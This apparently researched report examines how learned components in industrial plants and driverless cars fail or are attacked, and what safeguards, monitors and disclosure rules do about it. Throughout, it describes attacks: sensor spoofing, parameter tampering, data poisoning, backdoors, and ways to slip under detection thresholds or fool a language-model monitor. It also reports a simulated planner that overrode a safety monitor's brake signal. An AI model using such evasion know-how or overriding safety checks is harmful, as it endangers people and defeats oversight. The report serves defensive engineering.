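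**The same action can have different consequences.** Running the tank's pump for five minutes raises the water by 0.25 m, which is harmless if the level starts at 1.6 m but makes the tank overflow if it starts at 1.8 m. Ma, Guo and colleagues overstate the contrast with digital systems when they say that identical inputs to those systems give identical outputs. Two identical withdrawals from a bank account can also have different results if the first one empties it. They also conclude that checking an action in advance is fundamentally insufficient. Checking only the action is insufficient, but a check that also uses the water level would catch this overflow if the reading is accurate.

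**Errors grow as they pass around the loop.** This is true of some loops and false of others. Suppose an attacker pushes a car 0.1 m sideways at every step, and the car's controller leaves a fraction *g* of the existing error uncorrected:

**next error = *g* × (current error) + 0.1**

If *g* is 0.5, the error approaches 0.2 m and stops growing. If *g* is 1, the controller corrects nothing and the error reaches 1 m after ten steps. If *g* is 1.2, the controller amplifies the error, which reaches about 2.6 m in the same ten steps. Much of control engineering consists of keeping *g* below 1, which is one reason why a fooled model often has little effect on the machine.

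The controller can only correct an error it can observe. In the slow attack on the tank, it could not observe the error in the real level, so the error kept growing. The car that followed the attacker's screen still had its intended route, so it kept counteracting the attack. Ma, Guo and colleagues are right to warn that components in robots often fail to pass on how uncertain a reading is, so the robot acts on a doubtful reading as if it were reliable. But their survey doesn't establish how often errors grow rather than shrink.

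Actions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, when the tank is at 1.6 m, it is safe to run the pump for five minutes with the outlet open, or to close the outlet for five minutes with the pump off. Doing both at once raises the water by 0.10 m a minute, so it reaches the 2.0 m rim in four minutes.

Engineers can sometimes prevent this by writing down what each part assumes about the others. For example, they could allow the pump to run for five minutes only while the outlet is open. Ma, Guo and colleagues note that such agreements, called safety contracts, depend on good design and are still hard to apply in fast-changing surroundings. The contracts also depend on accurate information. An attacker who fakes a signal that the outlet is open can make the tank overflow even though the pump's controller follows its contract.

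## Dependence on learned components

The tank can overflow even if nobody fakes a signal and every component is sound. Suppose the learned controller runs in its supplier's data centre, and a digger cuts the network cable just after the pump has switched on at 1.6 m. The controller would have sent the right command to stop the pump, but the command cannot get through, so the pump keeps running and the water reaches the rim eight minutes later.

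Dependence is how much function a system loses when a component is wrong or absent. It is separate from vulnerability, so a component that is easy to attack may matter little to the system. A maintenance forecast may be easy to manipulate, but the plant would run for weeks without it. The tank's controller may have no flaws and still be a single point of failure, meaning that its loss stops the whole system. A second computer running the same model would protect the tank against a burnt-out chip, but not against an error in the model.

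### Fault, drift or attack

If a learned detector raises no alarm while the pressure rises and a pipe bursts, the cause could be a faulty pressure sensor, a change in the plant since training (concept drift), or someone who poisoned the training data, altered the detector's parameters or forged the readings. In each case, the log shows a series of readings and no alarm.

Some evidence narrows the possible causes. If the model's hash matches the signed one, nobody has replaced the file. If the sensor works on the test bench, it probably has no permanent fault, though radio interference might have disturbed it at the time. Investigators who kept the sensor readings can also rerun the model on them. This confirms the model's output, but without a specification it doesn't show whether training free of tampering would have produced the same answer.

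The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. A faulty sensor needs replacing, but after an attack the intruder may still be in the network. If the owner mistakes poisoning for drift and retrains on the same archive, the problem will return. CISA lists longer recovery among the effects of AI decisions that nobody can explain. The difficulty predates AI, though. Staff at Maroochy Shire mistook an attack on a system with no learned components for installation errors.

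### When the plant or the street changes

The tank's pressure detector learned from readings with a mean of 100 kilopascals and a standard deviation of 2, and raises an alarm above 106. If the readings follow a bell curve and arrive once a minute, the detector gives about two false alarms a day. If a new valve then raises the normal pressure to 103, the limit is only 1.5 standard deviations above the new mean, and the detector gives about 96 false alarms a day. CISA warns that such alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

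If the valve lowers the normal pressure to 97 instead, the false alarms almost disappear. But the detector also misses a reading of 105, which is now four standard deviations above normal. Drift in this direction is more dangerous because the detector seems to be working better.

A limit an engineer wrote down in advance would go out of date in the same way, but the engineer could look up the number and the reason for it, which is much harder with a large model.

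Streets also change, and in May 2026 videos appeared of driverless Waymo taxis behaving erratically in freeway construction zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) describes a six-week voluntary recall in which the company updated its software to better handle construction and emergency road closures. In November, California ordered the cars off its freeways. Waymo linked the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Roadworks can also cause hand-written driving rules to fail, so these events are weak evidence about learned components in particular, but they show that an update aimed at a known kind of change may not be enough.

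### Running the plant by hand

If the tank's controller fails, a worker can switch the pump by hand. Keeping the level between 1.2 and 1.8 m would mean switching it every 12 minutes, or 240 times in 48 hours, which is tedious but possible if the plant has enough staff who know how. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook a danger that the AI has missed.

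In its 2026 survey, the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without centralised control. Fifteen per cent considered themselves fully capable and 34 per cent partially capable, while 40 per cent did not know, as Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, also includes the 15 per cent figure, according to The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

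The survey question was about central control systems, which many plants had long before they had any AI. The answers therefore indicate how many plants have a manual fallback, but not how much skill operators have lost by relying on learned components. CISA doesn't measure that loss either.

Security executives in a separate SANS survey were more confident. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the office network, and 62 per cent expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS does not give the number of executives. Only 58 per cent of the executives' programmes required plant managers and frontline operators to attend incident drills, compared with 83 per cent for the office IT security team, so many of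 the people who would have to run the plant by hand may never have practised it.

### Relying on a supplier

Some industrial devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work, according to CISA. Their owners depend on the network, the supplier's data centre and the supplier's willingness to keep the service running. The AI function stops at once if the network fails, but the loss of the supplier may take longer to have an effect because equipment can often run for a while without updates or spare parts.

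SANS asked what would happen if a plant's main automation vendor disappeared tomorrow. Ten per cent of respondents said they could operate indefinitely, while 58 per cent said they would have to stop within a year. Hinton reports that 42 per cent thought changing vendors would take one to three years, and another 28 per cent thought it would take three to five. These answers cover automation in general, not only learned components. A learned component may make the change harder if the supplier keeps the model and its training data, because the owner would have neither to give to a new vendor.

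### One flaw in a thousand cars

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a certain flaw. On average, 10 cars have it. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, so the number is usually between 4 and 16. The chance that more than 30 cars have it is less than one in a million.

Now suppose all the cars run the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance of the flaw.

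| | Independent flaws | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of flawed cars | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance that no car has the flaw | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 have it | practically zero | 1% |

A city that can tow 50 cars in an evening would almost never have more flawed cars than it could tow if the flaws were independent. When the cars share a model, the city has a 1 per cent chance of facing 1,000 flawed cars, 20 times its towing capacity.

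Systems that share a flawed learned component may not all fail together, because the flaw has no effect until something triggers it. If every car misreads one unusual sign, only the cars that pass the sign are affected. But a storm or a power cut can trigger a flaw across a whole city, and an attacker who knows about the flaw can choose when to trigger it.

Conventional software can also fail on many machines at once when they share a component. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Unlike a crashed office computer, a stopped car may block an ambulance. However, when cars share a component, one correction can repair them all.

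### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

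According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A backlog of requests to remote staff may explain why the trouble began so long after the first signals went dark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They keep up with 19 a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and the last will wait nearly 14 minutes. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

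Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and workers had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo's count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so not all of them were at dark signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably confusing stops with vehicles.

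At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car.

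Nobody attacked the cars, and most of their decisions were apparently sound. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The fleet's weak point was that many cars needed approval at the same time from a limited number of people. A hand-written rule that asked for confirmation equally often would have produced the same queue, so the case is evidence more about shared dependence than about learning. A review that looked only for flaws in the driving model would have missed the problem.

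Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution early in its service and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. By the end of January it had an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This mark is a new input shared by every car in the region, so a false one could mislead them all.

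More remote staff would shorten the queue only for cars that can connect to them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo blames the backlog for the delays. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

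Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues to address in the current rule-making. But the changes dealt mainly with power cuts, and other city-wide events have since caused trouble. After gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, the mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

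### The case for relying on automation

People also get tired, misread dials and drive drunk, and a plant that avoids automation depends on them instead. Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of autonomous driving and "a record of improving road safety", but its post on the power cut gives no crash figures to support the safety claim.

Automation can also notice attacks that people miss. Hinton reports that dedicated OT detection platforms found 38 per cent of the incidents in the SANS survey, while human operators found 20 per cent. Those platforms do not necessarily use learned models, and several of the survey's sponsors sell monitoring tools. The figures also do not show how many of the incidents found by the platforms would later have been found by operators. But they suggest that a plant relying only on its operators to notice attacks would find fewer of them, or find them later.

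A shared model can perform better than people on average but still cause more harm when it fails. Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of stalling in a power cut, while a shared model has a 1 per cent chance of stalling all 1,000 cars. On average, 20 cars stall with human drivers and 10 with the model. If each stalled car does the same harm, the model halves the average harm.

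Stalled cars obstruct each other, however, so the harm may grow faster than the number of cars stalled. If it grows with the square of that number, the average harm is about 420 units for the human drivers and 0.01 × 1,000², or 10,000, for the model, which is 24 times as much. The model becomes the worse choice once harm grows faster than the number of stalled cars raised to the power of about 1.2.

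## Safeguards outside the learned component

Better training and checking make a learned component less likely to fail, but nobody can rule out a wrong output. A designer can assume that the component will sometimes be wrong and surround it with a simpler mechanism that limits what it can do. This safeguard only has to recognise that the next action would be dangerous, whether the cause is a printed patch, poisoned data or a flipped bit.

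### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known arrangement of this kind is Simplex. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits it to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. It has three parts: a main controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a backup controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that selects which controller's commands to use.

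*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all the safety limits, and recoverable if the backup controller could take over at that moment and keep the system safe from then on. An admissible state may not be recoverable, because physical objects have momentum. For example, a car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 30 metres per second has not yet hit anything, so its state can be admissible, but it is not recoverable because no brake could stop the car in time.

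The switching condition is

**keep the main controller if F(x, u) is in R; otherwise switch to the backup**

Here x is the current state, u is the command the main controller proposes, F predicts the resulting state, and R is the set of recoverable states. The decision module has to check the predicted state because the backup cannot recover the system once it has left R.

At the tank, the backup simply switches the pump off. The decision module forbids running the pump if the next level would exceed 1.9 m, which leaves 0.1 m for waves or a slow relay. Since the pump raises the water by 0.05 m a minute, the rule is

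**allow the pump only if reading + 0.05 ≤ 1.9**

Suppose an attacker has changed the learned controller's parameter *a* from 16 to 21, so that it runs the pump until the water reaches 2.1 m. At 1.90 m, the decision module switches the pump off because another minute of pumping would raise the level to 1.95 m. The level then moves between 1.85 and 1.90 m. The tank is fuller than its owner wants, but it does not overflow.

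The rule fails against the slow attack on the level sensor because the reading stays near 1.6 m. The rule therefore allows pumping, and the water reaches the rim after 80 minutes, as before. Simplex normally has this weakness because both controllers receive the same sensor data, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes.

An independent float switch can keep the pump from overfilling the tank. Its ball rises with the water and cuts the pump's power at 1.9 m, regardless of the sensor reading. In the slow attack, this happens after about 60 minutes, when the reading is 0.3 m too low. The switch can't stop someone from filling the tank with a hose, and the float can stick, so a worker has to test it periodically.

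The decision module also needs protection. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design guards only against faults in the main controller. If all three programs share a computer and its operating system crashes, the guarantee is lost. An attacker who takes over that operating system can also bypass the rule, but not the float switch.

### How far ahead to look

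Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They used a mathematical model of the robot to calculate in advance which states the backup could recover from. The decision module then only has to check whether the predicted state is one of them.

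In simulations based on the same model, predicting one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. The experimenters reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m.

The real robot did much worse. The next table totals the results for three curves and three choices of backup, again with deliberate faults in the main controller.

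| Prediction | Takeovers by the backup | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s ahead | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s ahead | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s ahead | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s ahead | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The safety proof was correct for the model, but the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues found a sufficient safety margin by experiment, so the real robot's safety depends partly on testing.

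They then used a neural network trained on human driving as the main controller and predicted 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. Excluding the start and finish, the backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The safeguard caused almost no delay, since each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control cycle.

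None of these tests involved an attacker trying to bypass the decision module, and an attacker may not need to. The screen that led a car off its route never put the car in an unsafe state, so nothing would have triggered a Simplex system to intervene.

Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to a car's perception. A conventional program checks the lidar data for obstacles and brakes if the learned detector has missed one. The program always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the program's settings. The designers use this condition to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

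An earlier version of this safeguard braked for obstacles in any lane. The new version uses lane markings detected by the learned component to ignore obstacles outside the vehicle's path. This reduces needless braking but makes the safeguard rely partly on a learned component. Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee still holds if only the obstacle detector fails. If the lane detector fails too, neither version guarantees safety, and the new one is at least as likely to fail as the old one.

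Such a double failure might be a rare accident, but an attacker could aim for it. In the test system, one network produces both outputs from the same sensor data, so a single disturbance might corrupt both. The guarantee also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. A laser that creates a false object in the lidar data could make the safeguard itself brake.

### What a false alarm costs

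Simplex requires a clear boundary between safe and unsafe states. Nobody has a formula for that boundary in tasks such as handling a cup, so researchers build monitors that estimate whether a task is going wrong. Two recent examples are *RoboMonitor* (2026), tested on a robot that packs reels, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which uses a robot model's internal values. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examined several monitors in simulation, including one that raises an alarm when the arm has stopped making progress.

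| Monitor and test | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboMonitor*, real robot, 40 trials | 15 of 18 | none |
| *Sparse Internal Features*, its best reported test | 99% | 3% of successful attempts |
| *Sparse Internal Features*, handling cups | 8 of 14 | 1 |
| *RESCUE*, progress monitor, OpenVLA-OFT | 87.9% | 7.25% of successful attempts |

The robot in *RoboMonitor* recovered from 13 of the 15 failures it detected. It had no false alarms in 40 trials, which is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent per trial.

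Even a low rate can be too high. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when it pays to stop the robot and start the task again at every alarm. They measured all costs in resets and set the time for a typical successful attempt at 0.1 resets. For the progress monitor, the break-even rate of false alarms is

**(0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090) ÷ 1.24 ≈ 1.0 per cent**

There were 0.159 failures for every successful attempt, and the monitor detected 87.9 per cent of them. Stopping a failure early saved the equivalent of 0.090 resets, because the alarm came on average at step 133 of 220. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24 resets, which is the time for a reset and a new attempt minus the time the interrupted attempt still needed. At the actual false-alarm rate of 7.25 per cent, the owner would have done better to ignore the monitor. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at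 the first step would save time overall only if its false-alarm rate were below 2.0 to 3.3 per cent, depending on the robot model and the timing of the false alarms.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed costs. Every failure in the study was a timeout, which wastes time but causes no damage. If each detected failure also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the break-even rate would be about 11 per cent, and the same monitor would be worth using.

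How a system responds to an alarm also matters. Of 66 failed attempts by one robot model, 14 included a moment from which the robot would probably have succeeded by carrying on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lets go if necessary and draws back, raised the number of recoverable failures to 34. In tests with a deliberately weakened robot, however, the script reduced that number.

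An alarm also gives little protection if the system can overrule it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter with crossing animals in which a conventional safety monitor signaled the car to brake, but the planning software scored its original plan higher and the car drove on. Later braking did not prevent a collision.

Adding monitors can catch more kinds of failure, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that it may also increase false alarms. Two independent monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, would together interrupt 5.9 per cent of successful attempts. *Cyber–Physical Systems* (2026), a tutorial on such protective layers, adds that their extra hardware and software give attackers more targets. Liu, Guo and colleagues note that if the monitor is a language model of the same family as the planner, one attack may fool both.

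### Physical laws and extra sensors

Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues argue in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning* that checking readings against physical models works well for cyber-physical systems because these systems operate repetitively and within a known range.

After 20 minutes of the slow attack, the tank's level reading is 0.1 m below the level calculated from the pump's running time and an outlet flow meter. A 2 per cent meter error would explain only 0.02 m of this difference. An alarm set for a 0.05 m difference therefore detects the attack within about 15 minutes, more than an hour before the tank overflows.

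An attacker who also controls the outlet meter can make the two agree. An attacker who lowers the reading by only 0.001 m a minute can stay below the threshold, though the overflow then takes more than six hours. The check also raises some false alarms, for instance when a meter drifts out of calibration.

Detailed physical models are often too slow to run on a small controller. Mertoguno and colleagues suggest training a lighter model to imitate them, which loses some precision. This also makes a learned component part of the safeguard, bringing back the weaknesses that the safeguard was supposed to protect against.

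Extra sensors protect against a single false reading. If three level sensors report 1.60, 1.61 and 1.20 m, the average is 1.47 m, but the median is still 1.60 m. But if two of the three report the same false value, the median is false too. Sensors of the same type often share a physical weakness, so a sound that disturbs a drone's gyroscope would probably disturb its spare too. Mertoguno and colleagues prefer to combine different kinds of measurement, for example by using a drone's position to estimate its tilt when the gyroscope fails. An attacker then has to falsify several physical quantities consistently.

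The voting rule also affects false alarms. Suppose each sensor has an independent 1 per cent chance a month of wrongly reporting a full tank. If either of two sensors can stop the pump, it stops needlessly in about 2 per cent of months. If two out of three must agree, this falls to 0.03 per cent. With the first rule, an attacker has to falsify both sensors to hide a full tank but only one to stop the pump. With the second, the attacker has to falsify two sensors for either purpose.

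### Shutdowns and restarts

The float switch is a simple safety shutdown system. Larger plants use safety controllers that have their own sensors and valves, like the ones Triton targeted. These controllers fail if an attacker can reprogram them or if nobody foresaw the danger and set a limit for it. A float switch has no program to change, but it can enforce only one limit.

Each shutdown interrupts service, and an attacker can cause one on purpose. Someone who ties up the tank's float when the water is at 1.6 m cuts off the pump, and customers drawing the water down by 0.05 m per minute empty the tank in 32 minutes. Stopping can also be unsafe, as it was when the Waymo cars blocked ambulances. One alternative is a reduced mode. In an example from *Cyber–Physical Systems*, a car whose antiskid control has failed may continue at up to 80 km/h.

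Because physical processes change slowly, a machine can sometimes coast safely while its controller restarts, provided the restart is quick enough. Mertoguno and colleagues describe a method called YOLO ("You Only Live Once"), which restarts a controller at regular intervals and reloads its software from read-only memory. For a learned controller, this would also undo an attacker's changes to parameters in working memory, such as flipped bits, but it would not remove a backdoor from the stored model.

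Other systems restart only when they detect a fault, so an attacker who can trigger that fault repeatedly may keep the controller out of service. Mertoguno and colleagues propose filtering out any input that has caused a crash, which stops an exact repeat but may not stop a new variant.

### One-way data and human approval

An AI system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance has to receive data from the plant but doesn't need to send commands back. CISA recommends that plants push data out to such systems without giving them permanent access to the plant's network, and use one-way transfers when data goes to the business network. An intruder in the AI supplier's data centre then has no open connection to the plant's equipment.

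A one-way connection out of the plant doesn't protect the data after it leaves. It also doesn't stop an attacker who falsifies sensor readings, brings in an infected maintenance laptop, or alters the forecast so that an engineer makes a bad decision. New model files still have to enter the plant, so their signatures need checking. With a one-way connection, a remote model can only give advice. A plant operator who wants a model to control the pump has to run it on site or accept a two-way connection.

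Requiring a person to approve the model's output before it reaches the actuator can stop an obviously dangerous command, but only if that person has time to think and trustworthy information. The operators at Natanz lacked trustworthy information because Stuxnet replayed earlier readings to them.

Approval is also slow. The tank's controller changes the pump's state every minute, so an operator would have to give 1,440 approvals a day and would soon agree to everything without looking. Requiring approval makes more sense for rare decisions, such as raising the target level. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The tank would overflow eight minutes after the pump stuck, so the owner needs an automatic limit even if someone is on duty.

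### The December 2025 guidance

The agencies behind the guidance published it on 3 December 2025. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led the work, with two other US agencies and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to check its output against other sources, such as a separate sensor.
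- Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, since an established technology may do the job.
- Set up governance and testing, starting on equipment that is not in production.
- Build in oversight and a way to fail safely.

Operators should define the limits of safe behaviour, log the AI's inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should also ask vendors to disclose what AI a product contains and to let the operator switch the AI off.

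CISA's firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. It reasons that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. Both problems can arise without an attacker, and the possibility of prompt injection strengthens the case. The statement doesn't rule out learned controllers in general, but CISA advises plants to limit their use for active control without a human in the loop.

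Much of this matches the engineering evidence, but the guidance, which is voluntary, gives no acceptable false-alarm rate and no general method for choosing when to fall back, so operators must decide both. It also suggests that operators can move from fixed safety thresholds towards anomaly detection as they gain experience. If the anomaly detector is learned, that change would bring back the risk of poisoning, so a plant would be wise to keep the fixed limits as well.

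### Where the research concentrates

Safeguards close to the actuator are also the most common subject of research on defending robots. Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026, for robots and related systems that use large AI models. The table shows eight of their twelve categories, and a record can count in more than one.

| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
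|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action commands, code and robot skills | 29 | 46 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Model, training data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| Network and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control, including emergency stops | 5 | 18 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |

Half of the attack records involve sensors and half involve action commands, while three quarters of the defence records involve action commands. This focus is reasonable because a check on the final command can stop an attack that entered at any earlier point. Execution control has 18 defences compared with 5 attacks, but this does not mean it has too many defences. However, Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that such a check may miss false memories or forged information about the surroundings, and that relying on it alone can cause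 more unnecessary stops.

These counts are a poor guide to risk, partly because some attacks are much easier to study than others. Anyone can download a robot model and test an adversarial patch on it in simulation, but few researchers have access to a company's fleet network. There would be many papers on patches even if criminals never used them. The two defence records for networks and outside services don't show that attacks there are rare. The Maroochy Shire attacker used a stolen radio set, and Triton's makers reached the safety controllers through the plant's computers.

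Counting defences also gives one that failed its first realistic test the same weight as one that works. Estimating risk requires knowing how many robots are exposed, how often people attack them, how often the attacks succeed and how much harm they do. The survey's records contain no such incident data.

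## Repair, disclosure and legal duties

Safeguards limit the harm a learned component can do, but they do not repair its weaknesses. These weaknesses fit badly into the system for repairing conventional software, which depends on a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The list gives each disclosed flaw a number. Suppliers, scanning programs and regulators use these numbers, so the owner of a server can find out whether it has a known flaw and whether there is a patch.

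### Heartbleed from report to patch

The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL is listed as CVE-2014-0160. Researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently, and the OpenSSL project released a corrected version, 1.0.1g, on 7 April 2014. The flaw affected versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f, so an administrator only had to check the version number and install the new release.

Many organisations decide what to patch first with the help of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 adds a number for how easy the flaw is to exploit to a number for its impact. An attacker can exploit Heartbleed over a network, without special conditions, without logging in and without any action by the victim. Each of these facts contributes a factor:

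**exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89**

The flaw can expose secrets but does not let the attacker alter data or stop the server, so only confidentiality counts towards the impact:

**impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60**

The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5.

### A vulnerability note about a training method

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, published a note in March 2020 about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network's parameters. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence such a classifier's inputs can force it to make arbitrary mistakes. The note has an internal number, VU#425163, but no CVE number.

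Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, asked what would happen if a flaw in a machine learning system were given a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier. The table compares the two cases.

| Step | Heartbleed | VU#425163 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | A missing length check | Researchers disagree |
| Notify the owner | The OpenSSL project | Nobody owns gradient descent |
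| List what is affected | Versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f | Every neural classifier trained this way |
| Score the severity | 7.5 | 10.0, according to Spring and colleagues |
| Release a fix | Version 1.0.1g | No practical fix known |
| Find unrepaired systems | Check version numbers | Ask suppliers, who rarely disclose how they train their models |

It is doubtful that gradient descent causes the vulnerability. In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, the attack depended only on the final weights, so it would work just as well if somebody had typed them in by hand. The note's formal definition is also too strong if taken literally, because it allows the change to the input to be smaller than any chosen limit, while that linear model provably keeps its answer when every input changes by less than 0.01.

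Spring and colleagues reached a score of 10.0 because CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, which they took to be a car crash. The exploitability is the same as Heartbleed's, but the impact rises to about 5.76 because the attack harms both integrity and availability and spreads from the model to the car. When damage spreads like this, CVSS multiplies the sum of exploitability and impact by 1.08, which gives 10.4, and caps the result at 10. In a program that sorts holiday photos, the same weakness might cause only a minor loss of integrity and score 5.3. The paper concludes that CVSS is probably unsuited to such weaknesses. CERT/CC left the scoring fields in its own note blank.

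Assigning vulnerability numbers to individual models would make it clearer which product is affected. Spring and colleagues give the example of a patterned T-shirt that hid its wearer from two widely available person detectors. The owner of such a detector could respond to a specific warning, such as by switching to an infrared camera. But many versions of these detectors exist, and nobody has a list of the products that use them. Spring and colleagues also expected that every released model would have an unresolved vulnerability entry, because in 2020 they knew of none that could resist an attacker who understood its defences.

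CERT/CC's analysts disagreed about whether VU#425163 should get a CVE number. The CVE rules at the time favoured assigning one, but several analysts considered VU#425163 a general type of weakness, like "buffer overflow". Such types belong in a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which already had an entry for adversarial inputs.

Security researchers usually give a supplier time to prepare a fix before they disclose a flaw, whereas machine-learning researchers usually publish without warning. Delay is less useful when there is no fix to prepare, though a supplier could still use the time to restrict a product or warn its customers.

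The process has worked for at least one learned component. CVE-2019-8760 describes a flaw in Apple's Face ID that could let a three-dimensional model of the owner's face unlock a phone. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". The case was unusually easy to classify because one company owned the machine learning model, distributed it in numbered software releases and had promised that it would keep other people out. Apple has not published details of the fix, so outsiders don't know how well it resists other fake faces.

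### How the CVE list treats models now

The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. The rules forbid the organisations that assign CVE numbers from deciding whether to assign one based solely on the type of technology, and they mention AI explicitly. A vulnerability should get a number even if no fix exists. If there is no secure way to use some product's functionality, all the products that rely on it share one number. This rule might suit VU#425163. However, each record must identify at least one affected product.

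Several other rules exclude much of what can go wrong in a cyber-physical system. Physical attacks generally don't count unless the product has a feature or a stated policy that defends against them, which may rule out stickers on road signs. Radio jamming doesn't count, and getting past "inherently imperfect detection", which describes a learned anomaly detector, generally doesn't either. A detector that a plant trains on its own data and never releases should not get a number. A product may get one if somebody has deliberately backdoored it.

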